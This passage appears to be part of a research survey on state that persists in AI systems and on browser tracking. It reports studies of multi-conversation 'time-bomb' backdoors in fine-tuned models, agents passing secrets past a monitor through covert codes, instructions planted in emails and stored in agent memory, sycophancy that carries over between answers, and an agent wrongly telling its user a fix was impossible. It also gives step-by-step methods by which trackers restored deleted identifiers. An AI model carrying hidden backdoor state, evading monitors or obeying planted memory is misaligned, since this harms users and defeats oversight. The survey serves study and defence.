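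In the first version of the attack, the researchers put the instructions in the system prompt. They ran 999 test cases in three equal groups: questions with no earlier state, questions with a carried state, and questions with all eight bits already set. In the second version, they fine-tuned six small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained the models on three quarters of the backdoor data plus 41,000 ordinary examples, and tested them on the remaining quarter of the backdoor data.

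| Models | Whole row correct, no earlier state | Whole row correct, with carried state | Activates when all bits are set | Activates when they are not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2) | 12.9–26.4% | 26.7–31.2% | 75.4–100% | 13.2–29.4% |
| Prompted, with reasoning (o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b) | 56.2–65.8% | 52.3–81.1% | 79.0–99.7% | 0.0–2.3% |
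| Fine-tuned (six open models) | 77.8–82.4% | 88.6–90.8% | 90.1–98.4% | 1.3–1.9% |

Requiring the whole row to be correct is a strict standard. When it had a carried state, GPT-4o got 84.5% of the individual bits right but got the complete row right only 30.3% of the time.

The carried-state column also measures whether a model detects signs in the new question, because the correct output is the OR of the carried row and those signs. A model that copies the row perfectly still fails if it misses a sign whose bit is not already 1. Most models nevertheless did better with a carried state than without one, probably because about half the bits in a random row are already 1, and missing a sign for one of those bits doesn't change the output. Some of the errors in both columns may come from GPT-4o's labels, since whether a worried café owner has described a cash-flow deficit can be a matter of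 judgement.

GPT-5.2, which appears in both prompted groups, carried the state forward exactly in 31.2% of cases with reasoning off and 81.1% at the high reasoning setting. Salem and colleagues suspect that reasoning models check for each sign and update the row before they begin the answer, but could not confirm this because OpenAI doesn't release the reasoning.

Fine-tuning mattered more than model size. Once fine-tuned, the smallest of the six models, with 0.6 billion parameters, carried state forward more accurately than any prompted model. A check of general quality would probably miss the backdoor that fine-tuning added, because on 10,000 ordinary examples the standard measures of prediction error differed by less than 1% between each backdoored model and a clean counterpart.

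False activations expose the backdoor to users who have not met its conditions. GPT-4.1 activated every time it should have, but also in 17.0% of the cases where it should not have. Testers would soon notice this in a financial assistant. The fine-tuned models had false activation rates below 2%.

### How long the state would survive

Suppose a user reveals one sign in each of eight conversations. The model writes the state in the first conversation and must read, update and pass it on in each of the next seven. If each handover succeeds independently with probability r, the state survives n handovers intact with probability rⁿ. The table sets r to the highest rate measured in each group.

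| Model | Rate per handover | Intact after three | Intact after seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted, no reasoning | 31.2% | 3% | 0.03% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, high reasoning | 81.1% | 53% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 75% | 51% |

Errors can also occur in the first conversation. Multiplying the last figure by the rate at which each model wrote a correct row from scratch lowers it to about 42% for the fine-tuned Llama model and 15% for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning.

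These are calculations, because Salem and colleagues did not run a full chain of conversations. Each of their tests was a single call with a randomly generated earlier state. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) adapted the time-bomb scenario and ran complete attacks across sessions, but it stored the state in the agent's persistent memory instead of its output text.

A real chain could do better or worse than the table's figures. Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misses a sign in one phrasing will tend to miss it in similar ones. The early handovers may also be harder than the tests, because a state with only one or two bits set hides fewer mistakes than a random row.

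The attack can still work if the row contains errors. If the model overlooks a sign, it gets another chance when the user next mentions the problem. If it sets a bit wrongly, the bomb ends up closer to activation than it should be. The chance that the backdoor eventually activates therefore differs from the chance that the state stays exact throughout.

The calculation's largest uncertainty is its assumption that every conversation begins with the previous answer in its context. When Xie and colleagues planted text that an agent had to retrieve itself, the text reached the new context only about half the time. If the text doesn't return, the state is not necessarily lost, because the older copy still exists and may return later, but the user may have to mention some signs again.

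### Evidence for the organic form

Games with a secret can indirectly test whether models use implicit memory spontaneously. In Hangman, the host must choose a word, keep it from the player and answer every guess consistently. A model whose only input is the public conversation can store the word only in its own visible replies, so a hidden code would be useful.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open models host the game. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted all the clues. A run counted as consistent if the model confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the alternatives, without having given the word away earlier. The models were consistent in 2 to 12% of runs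 when they saw only the public conversation, and in 82 to 98% when they could also keep their private reasoning between turns.

They also prove that the failure is unavoidable under certain conditions. Suppose two words fit the conversation so far, and the next guess requires a different answer for each. The model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same for either word, so the reply cannot be reliably correct for both. The proof assumes that nothing in the conversation distinguishes the two words. A hidden code would break this assumption by putting the word in the text in a form the player could not read. The low scores suggest that the models had no working code of this kind.

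Kocakir and Ugurdag got a similar result in November 2026 with a newer commercial product. They played five number-guessing games against ChatGPT Voice. In every game it claimed to have picked a number and then contradicted its own answers, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game its answers had ruled out every number except 73685, but it rejected that number when the player guessed it.

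Five games on one account are a small sample, and neither study searched the replies for codes. The models may also have failed to recognise that an unwritten choice would be lost, and so had no reason to hide anything.

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play repeated rounds in which one agent knew a secret with four possible values and the other had to act on it. They gave the agents no code for communicating the secret, told the sender not to reveal it, and had a monitor screen every message. After each round, the agents learned whether the receiver had acted correctly. After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents passed on the secret through ordinary-looking updates with 98.8% accuracy. Without its history of earlier rounds, the receiver's accuracy fell to 26.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The receiver needed that history to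 read the code, so this was not implicit memory in a stateless model.

Two other findings in that work come closer. In one game with Claude Opus 5 as the sender, the receiver still identified 13 of 16 secrets after losing its history, so it must have worked out most of the answers from the messages alone. In a separate test, the researchers asked fresh copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to match four values to four sentences about the weather, and senders and receivers favoured the same matching without having interacted. Copies of one model can therefore share expectations that serve as a code, which would make it easier to agree on one in the organic form. However, the researchers had asked for a matching, whereas a model working on an ordinary task would have to think of making one.

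Schulz and colleagues tested whether a model will adopt hidden state just because it is useful. They described an encoding to the models but rewarded only the correct final answer to a hidden calculation. A smaller model continued to do no better than guessing, but a much larger one, Qwen3.5-397B, began recording its running total in the encoding on its own and soon got every final answer right. This supports the idea that a model will carry hidden state if doing so improves its results, though the researchers had supplied the encoding and the state stayed within a single answer.

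The cover task in that experiment was unusually convenient because it consisted of repeated choices with no right answer, which could hold information without spoiling the text. Schulz and colleagues note that real agent transcripts are full of such choices, including the names a coding agent gives its variables. A scaffold that saves the agent's code and loads it in a later session would also bring back those names.

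## How much carried-over text changes later behaviour

Earlier text carried back into a model's context may change the next answer a great deal or not at all. Some researchers have measured the effect of ordinary history, which nobody wrote to influence later answers. Others have planted a sentence and checked whether models still followed it several turns, agents or sessions later.

### Earlier answers as precedents

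In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has just behaved in a certain way is more likely to do so again. Their framework, History Echoes, covers factual errors, refusals and sycophancy, which means giving in to the user's opinion or self-doubt. They ran 100 conversations for each combination of three open models and six question sets. In each conversation the user asked a series of questions on similar topics, and the researchers recorded whether each answer showed the behaviour.

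Let P(+|+) be the probability that the behaviour occurs right after an answer that showed it, and P(−|−) the probability that it stays absent after an answer without it. The measure of carry-over is their sum:

T = P(+|+) + P(−|−)

If the previous answer makes no difference, T is 1. Since P(−|−) = 1 − P(+|−), the excess over 1 has a simple meaning:

T − 1 = P(+|+) − P(+|−)

On one set of unsafe requests, for example, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time otherwise, a gap of 57 percentage points. The average gap across all models and question sets was 31 points.

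This average probably overstates the influence of history, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other. A model may refuse two similar unsafe requests simply because both deserve refusal. The researchers therefore ran another test, on Llama-3.1-8B only, in which they kept the question the same and varied what came before it.

| Behaviour | Gap with similar questions in a row (three models) | Gap with the question held fixed (Llama only) |
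|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 12–13 points | 3 points |
| Refusals | 57–59 points | 5–17 points |
| Sycophancy | 14–33 points | 13–20 points |

The columns cover different models, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that refusals persist mostly because the requests are similar, while a sycophantic answer makes the next one more likely. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, the carry-over largely disappeared, which fits either explanation. Two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had gaps of 2 to 14 points for factual errors and −1 to 40 points for sycophancy, again with similar questions in a row.

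### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of the conversation history from that of the question by writing the history themselves. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers filled the conversation with invented earlier answers, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it changed the previous total by the right amount, so an earlier error in the total did not automatically make a later answer wrong.

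Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Smaller models also lost accuracy when the history was flawless, because long contexts are harder to use. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a flawless history, but they also got worse as the errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since another mistake is a likely continuation after many mistakes.

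The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, removing earlier turns from the context helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Many current models reason, so self-conditioning may now be weaker than these 2025 results suggest. The task was also artificial, although the researchers report the same failure on more realistic agent benchmarks.

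### What compaction does to a decision

In these experiments the model could still see its earlier answers. Compaction replaces them, and Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied how it affected one coding agent's plan. The agent ran Qwen3.8-27B in Pi, an open-source scaffold. Its user had complained that text copied from Pi with the mouse contained stray line breaks and spaces. In its private reasoning, the agent decided to write an extension that would intercept Pi's own copy function. Its context filled up before it had written any of the extension, and Pi compacted the history. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that an extension could not intercept the copy.

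The researchers saved the session just before the compaction and continued it from that point many times, varying how the scaffold compacted it. Separate AI graders read the finished code and, without being told which method each run had used, judged whether the agent had kept to its plan.

| What the agent had after compaction | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| The full history, with compaction switched off | 15 of 15 |
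| Its visible messages word for word, guidance on what was missing, and a tool that could look up old reasoning | 24 of 35 |
| The same, with most of the guidance removed | 20 of 35 |
| The same as in the 24 of 35 runs, but with no access to old reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| A digest assembled by fixed rules | 12 of 35 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

All of the compaction methods leave out the model's reasoning, so a search of the compacted text would not have found the agent's plan in any condition. Yet the agent followed that plan about twice as often with the best method as with the digest or the summary.

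Woolford and Suzuki think the agent's visible messages preserved traces of the decision. For example, soon after the idea first came up, the agent wrote that it would check how extensions connect to the terminal interface, a step that makes sense only if interception might work. Among the 70 runs without access to old reasoning, 28 repeated or paraphrased that sentence, and 21 of those (75%) kept the plan. Of the other 42 runs, 19 (45%) kept it. It is plausible that this ordinary text carried state that nobody meant to store in it, but the figures don't prove that the sentence made the difference, because the agents that returned to it may simply have been more thorough.

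Compaction also changed what the agent was cautious about. Most runs that abandoned the plan did so because the agent had come to believe interception was impossible. Agents in six of the 15 uncompacted runs raised similar doubts, but they still had the reasoning that had resolved those doubts. In 26 of the 35 summaries it wrote, the model stated without qualification that interception could not work, and some agents then said they had confirmed this themselves. The best method included guidance to treat earlier statements as claims to check, and agents often did. Removing this guidance lowered the success rate by too little for the test to distinguish from chance.

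A negative summary did not clearly predict failure with Qwen. In 20 runs with GPT-6.1 Terra, a hosted model, every summary described the investigation as finished, and none of the runs kept the plan. In another 20 runs, the same model received the messages word for word but had no access to old reasoning, and 14 runs kept the plan.

The researchers registered their main tests in advance, but all the results come from one session, which they picked because compaction had visibly derailed it. They also designed the method that performed best. The experiment shows that compaction can reverse a decision, but provides little evidence of how often this happens.

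### Text planted in one conversation

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted text and counted an answer as contaminated if it reflected that text. The planted text consisted of false facts, preferences (such as always recommending one programming language), instructions that override a rule, and personas (a style or a sign-off). In the main persistence test, Wang planted the text in a conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, added unrelated turns, and then asked a question that would bring out the behaviour. A longer check covered GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen coding models.

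| Planted text | Llama, at once | Llama, after 10 turns | Other models, after 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 on all three |
| Instruction | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 on GPT-4o-mini, 0 of 5 on each Qwen model |
| Persona | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 5 on GPT-4o-mini, 0 of 5 on each Qwen model |
| False fact | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 on GPT-4o-mini, 5 of 5 on each Qwen model |

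Ten runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is 72% to 100% for a score of 10 out of 10, and 2% to 40% for 1 out of 10. Only preferences gave the same result on every model. In three of the twelve combinations in the longer check, no run showed the behaviour right after planting but all five did 20 turns later, so an immediate test would have missed it.

These figures measure how long a model keeps following planted text within one conversation, because the text never had to persist between sessions or be retrieved by a search. In a separate panel of 20 models, contamination rates ranged from 20% to 100%. Larger models were not reliably safer, although the matched comparison of model sizes covered only seven models.

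Wang withdrew several statistics that appeared in earlier versions of the work. One of them, a significance test on 6,000 runs of ordinary tasks, could not be reproduced from the saved data. Wang now reports those runs only descriptively, with planted state shifting behaviour by about 5% on average and leaving the rate of task success almost unchanged. Wang also withdrew the test behind a logging comparison, a statistic on how the mechanisms of contamination interact, and some figures on defences. Wang did not withdraw the persistence counts above or the results for chains of agents.

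### Spread between agents, and whether a model can check itself

To see whether contamination spreads, Wang built a chain of four agents called the planner, executor, specialist and validator. All four used GPT-4o-mini, each with its own context, and Wang planted text only in the planner. Over 100 runs, the share of contaminated outputs rose along the chain:

| Planner | Executor | Specialist | Validator |
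|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47% | 72% | 75% |

In at least 35 of the runs, therefore, the validator's output was contaminated even though the planner's looked clean. The planted material could travel through messages, tool results or a shared registry of tools, so checking only the planner's output was not enough. Most of the increase in contamination came at the specialist, so each extra agent may not add a fixed amount.

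Wang also tested whether models could catch the problem themselves when asked to check their answers in the same context. The results were inconsistent. Contamination stayed at 75% on GPT-4o-mini and fell from 100% to 55% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Claude Sonnet 4 it rose from 70% to 80%, a difference of only two runs out of 20.

Sending the answer to a fresh call that did not contain the planted text worked better. In a separate test, again with 20 runs per condition, it reduced contamination on all eight models by between 20% and 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Wang found it less effective for planted preferences, because a false fact can be checked against the model's existing knowledge but a preference cannot. If a supervising agent shares a context with the agent it checks, the same text can mislead both.

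### Text planted in an earlier session

Planted text can affect a later session only if it is stored somewhere that session reads. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads, and recorded whether the agent copied them into its memory file or its list of scheduled tasks. They then ran five fresh sessions, one after another, and checked whether the agent carried out the stored instructions. Of their 101 attack tasks, 66 used this multi-session design, and the other 35 tested attacks within a single session.

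The five models differed widely in how much they stored. GPT-5.4 copied 3% of the attacks aimed at scheduled tasks (one of 30), while Qwen3-235B copied 93%. The stored text did not steadily lose its effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out instructions from its memory file in 30.6% of tasks in the first follow-up session and 36.1% in the fifth. Xu and colleagues explain that the file stays the same while the conversation restarts, so the model gets almost the same input each session. This may also explain why Wang's personas faded on some models, because there new turns accumulated around the planted text, whereas a new session would have cleared them.

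Models did not always act on the instructions they had stored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 22% of the attacks on its memory file and later acted on each of the stored attacks at least once. GLM-5 acted on only 44% of those it had stored, because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

Xie and colleagues measured each stage of this path separately in their two-session test. They ran 486 cases set in online shopping, travel and finance on five models, with three repetitions per case.

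| Stage | Success rate | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stores the text | 77.4% of attempts | The model refuses (71.3% of failures) |
| The text reaches the new context | 86.3% of stored cases | The agent never runs a retrieval |
| The agent acts on it | 64.6% of cases that reach the context | The agent keeps its existing criteria (52.7% of failures) |
| Whole path | 41.9% of attempts | |

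The whole path should equal the product of the stages, but the averages multiply to slightly more than the reported total:

0.774 × 0.863 × 0.646 ≈ 0.432

The 1.3-point difference arises because these rates are averages over models and settings. The formula holds within each model and setting, but multiplying the averages generally gives a different result from averaging the products.

Averaging each stage across models and then multiplying the averages can distort the overall rate, as two models in the shopping tests show. GLM-5.1 stored only 37.0% of the planted texts but acted on all that reached its context, which came to 34.6% of all planted texts. Llama-3.1-8B stored 96.3% but acted on only 39.6% of those that reached its context, which came to 28.4% overall. These overall rates average 31.5%, but multiplying the stage averages gives 39.0% because the two models are weak at different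 stages. Most of this distortion cancels out across all the models and settings.

### Why preferences persist in one experiment and fail in another

Xie and colleagues also found that, over the whole path, attacks succeeded in 73.6% of cases when the aim was to plant a fact, 35.5% when it was to change the agent's actions, and only 6.8% when it was to plant a preference. By contrast, the preferences in Wang's work never faded.

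The choice of models cannot explain this, because Llama-3.1-8B appears in both experiments. With Wang it followed the planted preference in all ten runs and rejected the false fact in all ten. In the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, planted preferences succeeded on the same model in 0% of cases in shopping and travel and 11.1% in finance, while planted facts succeeded in 18.5% to 63.0%. The experiments differ in other ways:

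| | Wang | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preference | A general habit, such as recommending one language or writing formally | A bias towards a particular choice in a task that already has criteria |
| Where the text was | In the same conversation | In storage that outlasted the session |
| What had to happen | The model had to keep following it | The agent had to store it, bring it back and follow it |
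| What counted as success | The answer reflected the preference | The agent made the choice the attacker wanted |

The extra stages account for only part of the difference. On average, about 67% of planted texts (77.4% × 86.3%) reached the later context. If preferences got there at the same rate, the agent followed roughly one in ten of those it saw, since only 6.8% of all planted preferences succeeded. The actual rate at which preferences reached the context may have been higher or lower.

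Most of the loss therefore seems to come at the last stage, where the planted preference competes with reasons the agent already has. A planted preference can settle which programming language the agent uses when a user asks for help with code without naming one, but it has to override the user's own criterion when the user asks for the cheapest suitable flight. Xie and colleagues say preferences did so badly because they had to override existing criteria. Wang, conversely, says preferences persisted because the model had no basis for rejecting them.

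The same idea can explain why facts showed the opposite result. Wang's false facts contradicted common knowledge, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, so a model could often correct them. A model usually has no independent knowledge of a particular shop's products or a customer's booking, so it may accept a stored statement about them.

Contamination also depends on the task. When Wang used the same planting method on GPT-4o-mini, contamination was 27.8% in code recommendations and 98.9% in security analysis.

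If this explanation is right, the same planted preference should succeed when the user leaves the choice open and mostly fail when the user states a criterion. Neither experiment tested this by varying the request while keeping the preference and its carrier the same.

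## How trackers restored deleted identifiers

Deleting a stored value lasts only if nothing restores it, and by 2005 advertisers had a commercial reason to restore cookies. *Flash Cookies and Privacy* (Soltani, Canty and colleagues, 2009) cites several studies in which over 30% of users deleted first-party cookies, those set by the site being visited, about once a month. Each deletion made a returning visitor look like a new one, so sites overestimated their audiences and advertisers overpaid. In 2005 an advertising company, United Virtualities, announced a "backup ID system" for cookies, which it said no commercial anti-spyware program could delete.

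Soltani and colleagues took the word "respawn" from video games to describe the recreation of a cookie that a user has deleted. The methods below all restore the identifier from a copy kept somewhere else in the browser or on the computer. (Trackers can also rebuild it from the browser's characteristics, with no stored copy.)

### Checking every copy and filling the gaps

Respawning needs at least two places that can hold a value and a script that runs on every visit. It typically works like this:

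1. On the first visit, the script creates an identifier and writes it to every store available.
2. On later visits, it looks for the cookie. If the cookie is there, the script copies its value to the other stores, which refills any that the user has emptied.
3. If the cookie is missing, the script reads the other stores in turn until one of them returns a value.
4. It writes that value back to the cookie and to every other empty store.
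5. If all the stores are empty, it treats the browser as new.

Soltani (2011), a technical supplement to *Flash Cookies and Privacy II*, found this logic in code from KISSmetrics, which measured audiences for other companies' websites. Hulu, a video site and KISSmetrics customer, also had its own simpler version. In both, an existing cookie took precedence over the other copies, so the script had to look for old copies before anything issued a new cookie. Otherwise, the new value would have overwritten them.

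Respawning is hard for a user to notice. Someone who clears their cookies and returns to a site expects to find a new cookie. They would have to compare its value with the old one to learn that it was the same cookie.

### Flash objects

Adobe Flash was a browser plug-in that played video and animation. It let programs save data on the user's computer in files called local shared objects, or Flash cookies. A video player could save its volume setting, and a music player could store part of a song in case the connection failed. Programs could also save an identifier in these files.

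Flash cookies suited trackers better than ordinary cookies. They could hold 100 kilobytes by default, compared with 4 for an ordinary cookie, and had no expiry date unless the developer set one. Most importantly, Flash stored them in its own folder, outside the browser's control. Clearing the browser's cookies, history and cache did not affect them, and the private browsing modes of 2009 still let Flash read them. All the browsers on a computer shared the folder, so a tracker could recognise the same person in Firefox and Internet Explorer.

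In July 2009, Soltani and colleagues visited about ten pages on each of the 100 most popular websites. They found 281 Flash cookies on 54 of the sites. The most common names were "volume", which appeared 21 times, and "userid", which appeared 20 times. On 31 sites, at least one Flash cookie had the same value as an ordinary cookie. There were 41 such matches, and 37 of them belonged to third parties, mostly advertising networks.

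A matching value makes respawning possible but doesn't prove that it happens. To test for it, the researchers deleted the ordinary cookies and cleared the cache, but kept the Flash cookies, and then revisited the sites. They named six sites where the old value returned, including Hulu, AOL and MapQuest. On some of them, a third party's Flash cookie had restored one of the site's own cookies.

The industry's opt-out scheme recorded a user's refusal in a cookie, so deleting cookies also erased the refusal. When the researchers opted out of tracking by the measurement company QuantCast and then deleted their cookies, the Flash cookie restored QuantCast's identifier but not the opt-out. Only four of the 100 sites' privacy policies mentioned tracking with Flash.

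Starting with version 10.3, Flash let browsers delete its stored objects. *Web Tracking* (Bujlow, Carela-Español and colleagues, 2015) reports that all the main browsers had come to do this when clearing ordinary cookies. By then, trackers could keep copies of their identifiers in other places.

### ETags and the browser cache

A browser caches images, scripts and other files so that it doesn't have to download them again on every visit. To check whether a cached file is out of date, it can use an ETag, a version label that the server sends with the file. When the browser next needs the file, it sends the label back. If the file hasn't changed, the server sends a short reply saying so, and the browser uses its cached copy.

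The server chooses the ETag and the browser returns it without interpreting it, as it does with a cookie. A server that gives each visitor a different ETag for the same file can recognise the visitor when the ETag comes back. Bujlow and colleagues put the maximum length of an ETag at 81,864 bits, which is ample room for an identifier.

KISSmetrics stored each visitor's identifier in the browser cache in two places. Its customers' pages loaded a small script that contained only the identifier, and the script's ETag had the same value. The server set the script to expire from the cache in December 2038. The cached script was enough to preserve the identifier, but the browser also sent the ETag to KISSmetrics each time it requested the script again, along with the address of the page the user was on.

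KISSmetrics gave a visitor the same identifier on every customer's site. Soltani showed that the company could follow a browser from the technology news site GigaOM to the music service Spotify even when the browser blocked all cookies and ran in private mode. A user would also have had to clear the cache after each website to prevent this. Hulu and KISSmetrics had stopped respawning by 29 July 2011.

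### Evercookie

The programmer Samy Kamkar had already demonstrated a script that saves a value in many kinds of browser storage and recreates any copies the user removes (Kamkar, *evercookie*, 2010). The NYU Privacy Research Group's *A proof-of-concept nearly irrevocable cookie* highlights several of these stores, including ETags, the pixel colours of a cached image, and a storage feature of Internet Explorer. To use the image, the server generates one whose colours represent the identifier, and a script later reads the colours back from the cached copy.

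Evercookie showed that a tracker can store an identifier in anything that a website can change on one visit and observe on the next, even a feature not meant for storage. As browsers gained features, the number of possible stores grew. Bujlow and colleagues describe a 2014 case in which a script from the Chinese social network Weibo saved an item in IndexedDB, a browser database for web applications. The item matched the site's Flash cookie and its ordinary cookies.

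### Identifiers stored one bit at a time

Some browser features store only a single bit, a yes or a no. According to *SoK*, a survey of web tracking (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), any browser interface that preserves even one bit could help a tracker restore an identifier. With 32 such bits, a tracker can distinguish about 4.3 billion (2³²) browsers.

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a feature of this kind, lets a website tell browsers to contact it only over encrypted connections. The browser stores the instruction and automatically upgrades later requests to encrypted ones, even if a link specifies an unencrypted address. This protects users from anyone intercepting unencrypted requests.

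An HSTS record tells the browser to use encrypted connections for a domain. A tracker that controls 32 domains can assign one bit of an identifier to each and create a record only for the domains whose bit is 1. On a later visit, a page requests something from all 32 domains using http:// addresses. The browser switches to https:// for the domains that have a record, so the tracker can reconstruct the identifier by checking which requests arrive encrypted.

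The team behind WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, caught trackers doing this with 32 subdomains (Willison, 2018). According to WebKit's *Protecting Against HSTS Abuse*, Safari responded by requiring a separate visit to each domain to set its bit, and by limiting how many redirects a site could chain together. A tracker could no longer set a long identifier without a delay that users would notice. These changes preserved HSTS protection for ordinary sites, which deleting all the records would have removed.

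Favicons, the small icons that browsers show in tabs and bookmarks, can also store an identifier. A site can have different icons for different pages, and each icon's presence or absence in the browser's cache can represent one bit. In *Tales of Favicons and Caches* (2021), Solomos, Kristoff and colleagues found that browsers including Chrome, Safari and Brave kept favicons in a separate cache that the usual commands for clearing browsing data did not empty. An icon could stay there for up to a year. Private windows could not add icons to the cache but did read from it, so a site could recognise a private visitor who had been there once in a normal window.

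In their demonstration, each bit of the identifier corresponded to a page on one website. To store the four-bit identifier 0101, the site sends the browser through the second and fourth pages on the first visit and supplies an icon for each. On the next visit, it sends the browser through all four pages. The browser requests only the first and third icons because it already has the other two, so the site can tell that the second and fourth bits are 1s. The site withholds the requested icons so that the record stays the same for future visits.

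Storing 32 bits took about 2.5 seconds and reading them took about 5. Solomos and colleagues reduced the reading time to about 2 seconds by taking part of the identifier from browser characteristics that rarely change. They reported the problem to the affected browser makers, who began working on fixes. Their work shows that the method was practical, but it doesn't show that any tracker used it.

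Unlike an identifier stored whole, one spread over many records can change into another when a single record disappears. A 1 becomes a 0, and the tracker reads a different identifier, possibly somebody else's. Spreading is therefore most useful in stores that users do not clear at all, such as the favicon cache in 2021.

### How common respawning was

Flash-based respawning became less common on popular sites soon after the 2009 study. In July 2010, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor looked for it on the 100 most popular sites and 500 randomly chosen ones. MediaPost's *Have Web Sites Cut Back On Flash Cookies?* reports that they found it on two of the popular sites and none of the others, and that Adobe paid for part of the work. Ayenson, Wambach and colleagues (2011) repeated the 2009 survey and also found respawning on two sites. In *The Web Never Forgets*, Acar, Eubank and colleagues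 (2014) automated the search and found Flash respawning on ten sites.

| Survey | Sites checked for respawning | Flash cookies | Sites with respawning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltani and colleagues, 2009 | 100 most popular | 281 on 54 sites | 6 named |
| McDonald and Cranor, 2010 | 100 most popular | Not given here | 2 |
| McDonald and Cranor, 2010 | 500 at random | Not given here | 0 |
| Ayenson and colleagues, 2011 | 100 most popular | 100 on 37 sites | 2 |
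| Acar and colleagues, 2014 | 200 most popular | Not given here | 10 |

The rows do not show a clear trend because the researchers used different site lists and methods. A search for one kind of store also misses the others. In a July 2011 crawl of the 10,000 most popular sites, Soltani identified 31 with the KISSmetrics script, and on all of them the ETag matched the cookie. A survey that checked only Flash would have missed the copy in the ETag. Less use of Flash also did not mean less tracking. Soltani reports that the number of ordinary cookies on the top 100 sites rose from 3,602 to 5,675 between the 2009 and 2011 surveys.

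### The move to first-party storage

Safari and Firefox began to block or separate third-party cookies by default between 2018 and 2020. Trackers responded by keeping their identifiers in first-party cookies, which belong to the site the user is visiting. Browsers cannot block all first-party cookies without breaking logins and shopping baskets. Vekaria and colleagues report that nearly 90% of websites now have first-party tracking cookies, and that third-party scripts set 96% of them.

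Böttger, Khouja and colleagues (2026) report a lower figure in *From Third-Party to First-Party*. They crawled about 25,000 sites with third-party cookies switched off and found signs of first-party or server-side tracking on just over 54%. In server-side tracking, the website's own server collects the data and sends it to the tracking company, so the browser may never contact that company. The difference could come from their sample, which extended to the 500,000th most popular site, and from their definition of a tracking cookie. They counted only cookies that lasted more than 90 days, were long enough to identify a user and had a different value in each crawl.

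Blocking lists were designed for trackers that had their own domains. Two widely used lists covered only 27.5% of the addresses that served the tracking scripts in this study. Over 8% of the requests for these scripts went to a first party, and a list of trackers' domains does little to block such requests. The researchers wrote 181 more rules based on the parameters in web addresses. In a test on addresses that the existing lists had missed, the new rules caught 63% of those with tracking scripts and wrongly matched 3% of the others.

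These figures count identifiers and the scripts that use them, so they cannot be compared with the earlier respawning figures. A first-party cookie disappears when the user clears it, unless the site has another copy. Between 2020 and 2021, Firefox, Chrome and Safari began keeping separate caches for each site, which stops a copy cached on one site from restoring an identifier on another. Vekaria and colleagues warn that respawning within a single site may still be possible, because the site can still use its own cookies, stored data and cached files together.

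### The arithmetic of redundancy

A tracker with many copies can tolerate very thorough cleaning. Let c₁ be the probability that a cleanup empties the first store, c₂ the probability that it empties the second, and so on up to n stores. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one copy survives is

P = 1 − (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)

With ten stores and a 95% chance of emptying each, this gives

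P = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The cleanup leaves an average of only 0.5 copies out of ten. But at least one copy remains 40% of the time, and one is enough to restore the identifier to all ten stores.

| Number of stores | Some copy survives if each store is cleared 95% of the time | Some copy survives if each store is cleared 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
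| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

The cleanup would have to empty each of the ten stores about 99.5% of the time to lower the identifier's survival rate to 5%, the rate for a single store.

Refilling also makes repeated cleaning less effective. Suppose the user cleans the ten stores twice. Without refilling, the chance that any copy survives both cleanups is about 2.5%. If the user visits the tracker's site in between, the tracker can use any surviving copy to refill all ten stores, and the chance rises to 16% (0.40 × 0.40). After three cleanups with a visit between each, it is 6.5%, compared with about 0.1% without refilling.

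Assuming independence is generous, because a browser's "clear data" command empties most stores together and misses the same ones every time. If it never clears one of the stores, that store's c is 0, so the product is 0 and P is 1. In 2009, this was true of Flash storage for anyone who relied on the browser's own controls. Clearing the other nine stores perfectly would have made no difference, so a defender gains most by finding the store that nobody clears.

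### Copies of a fact in an agent system

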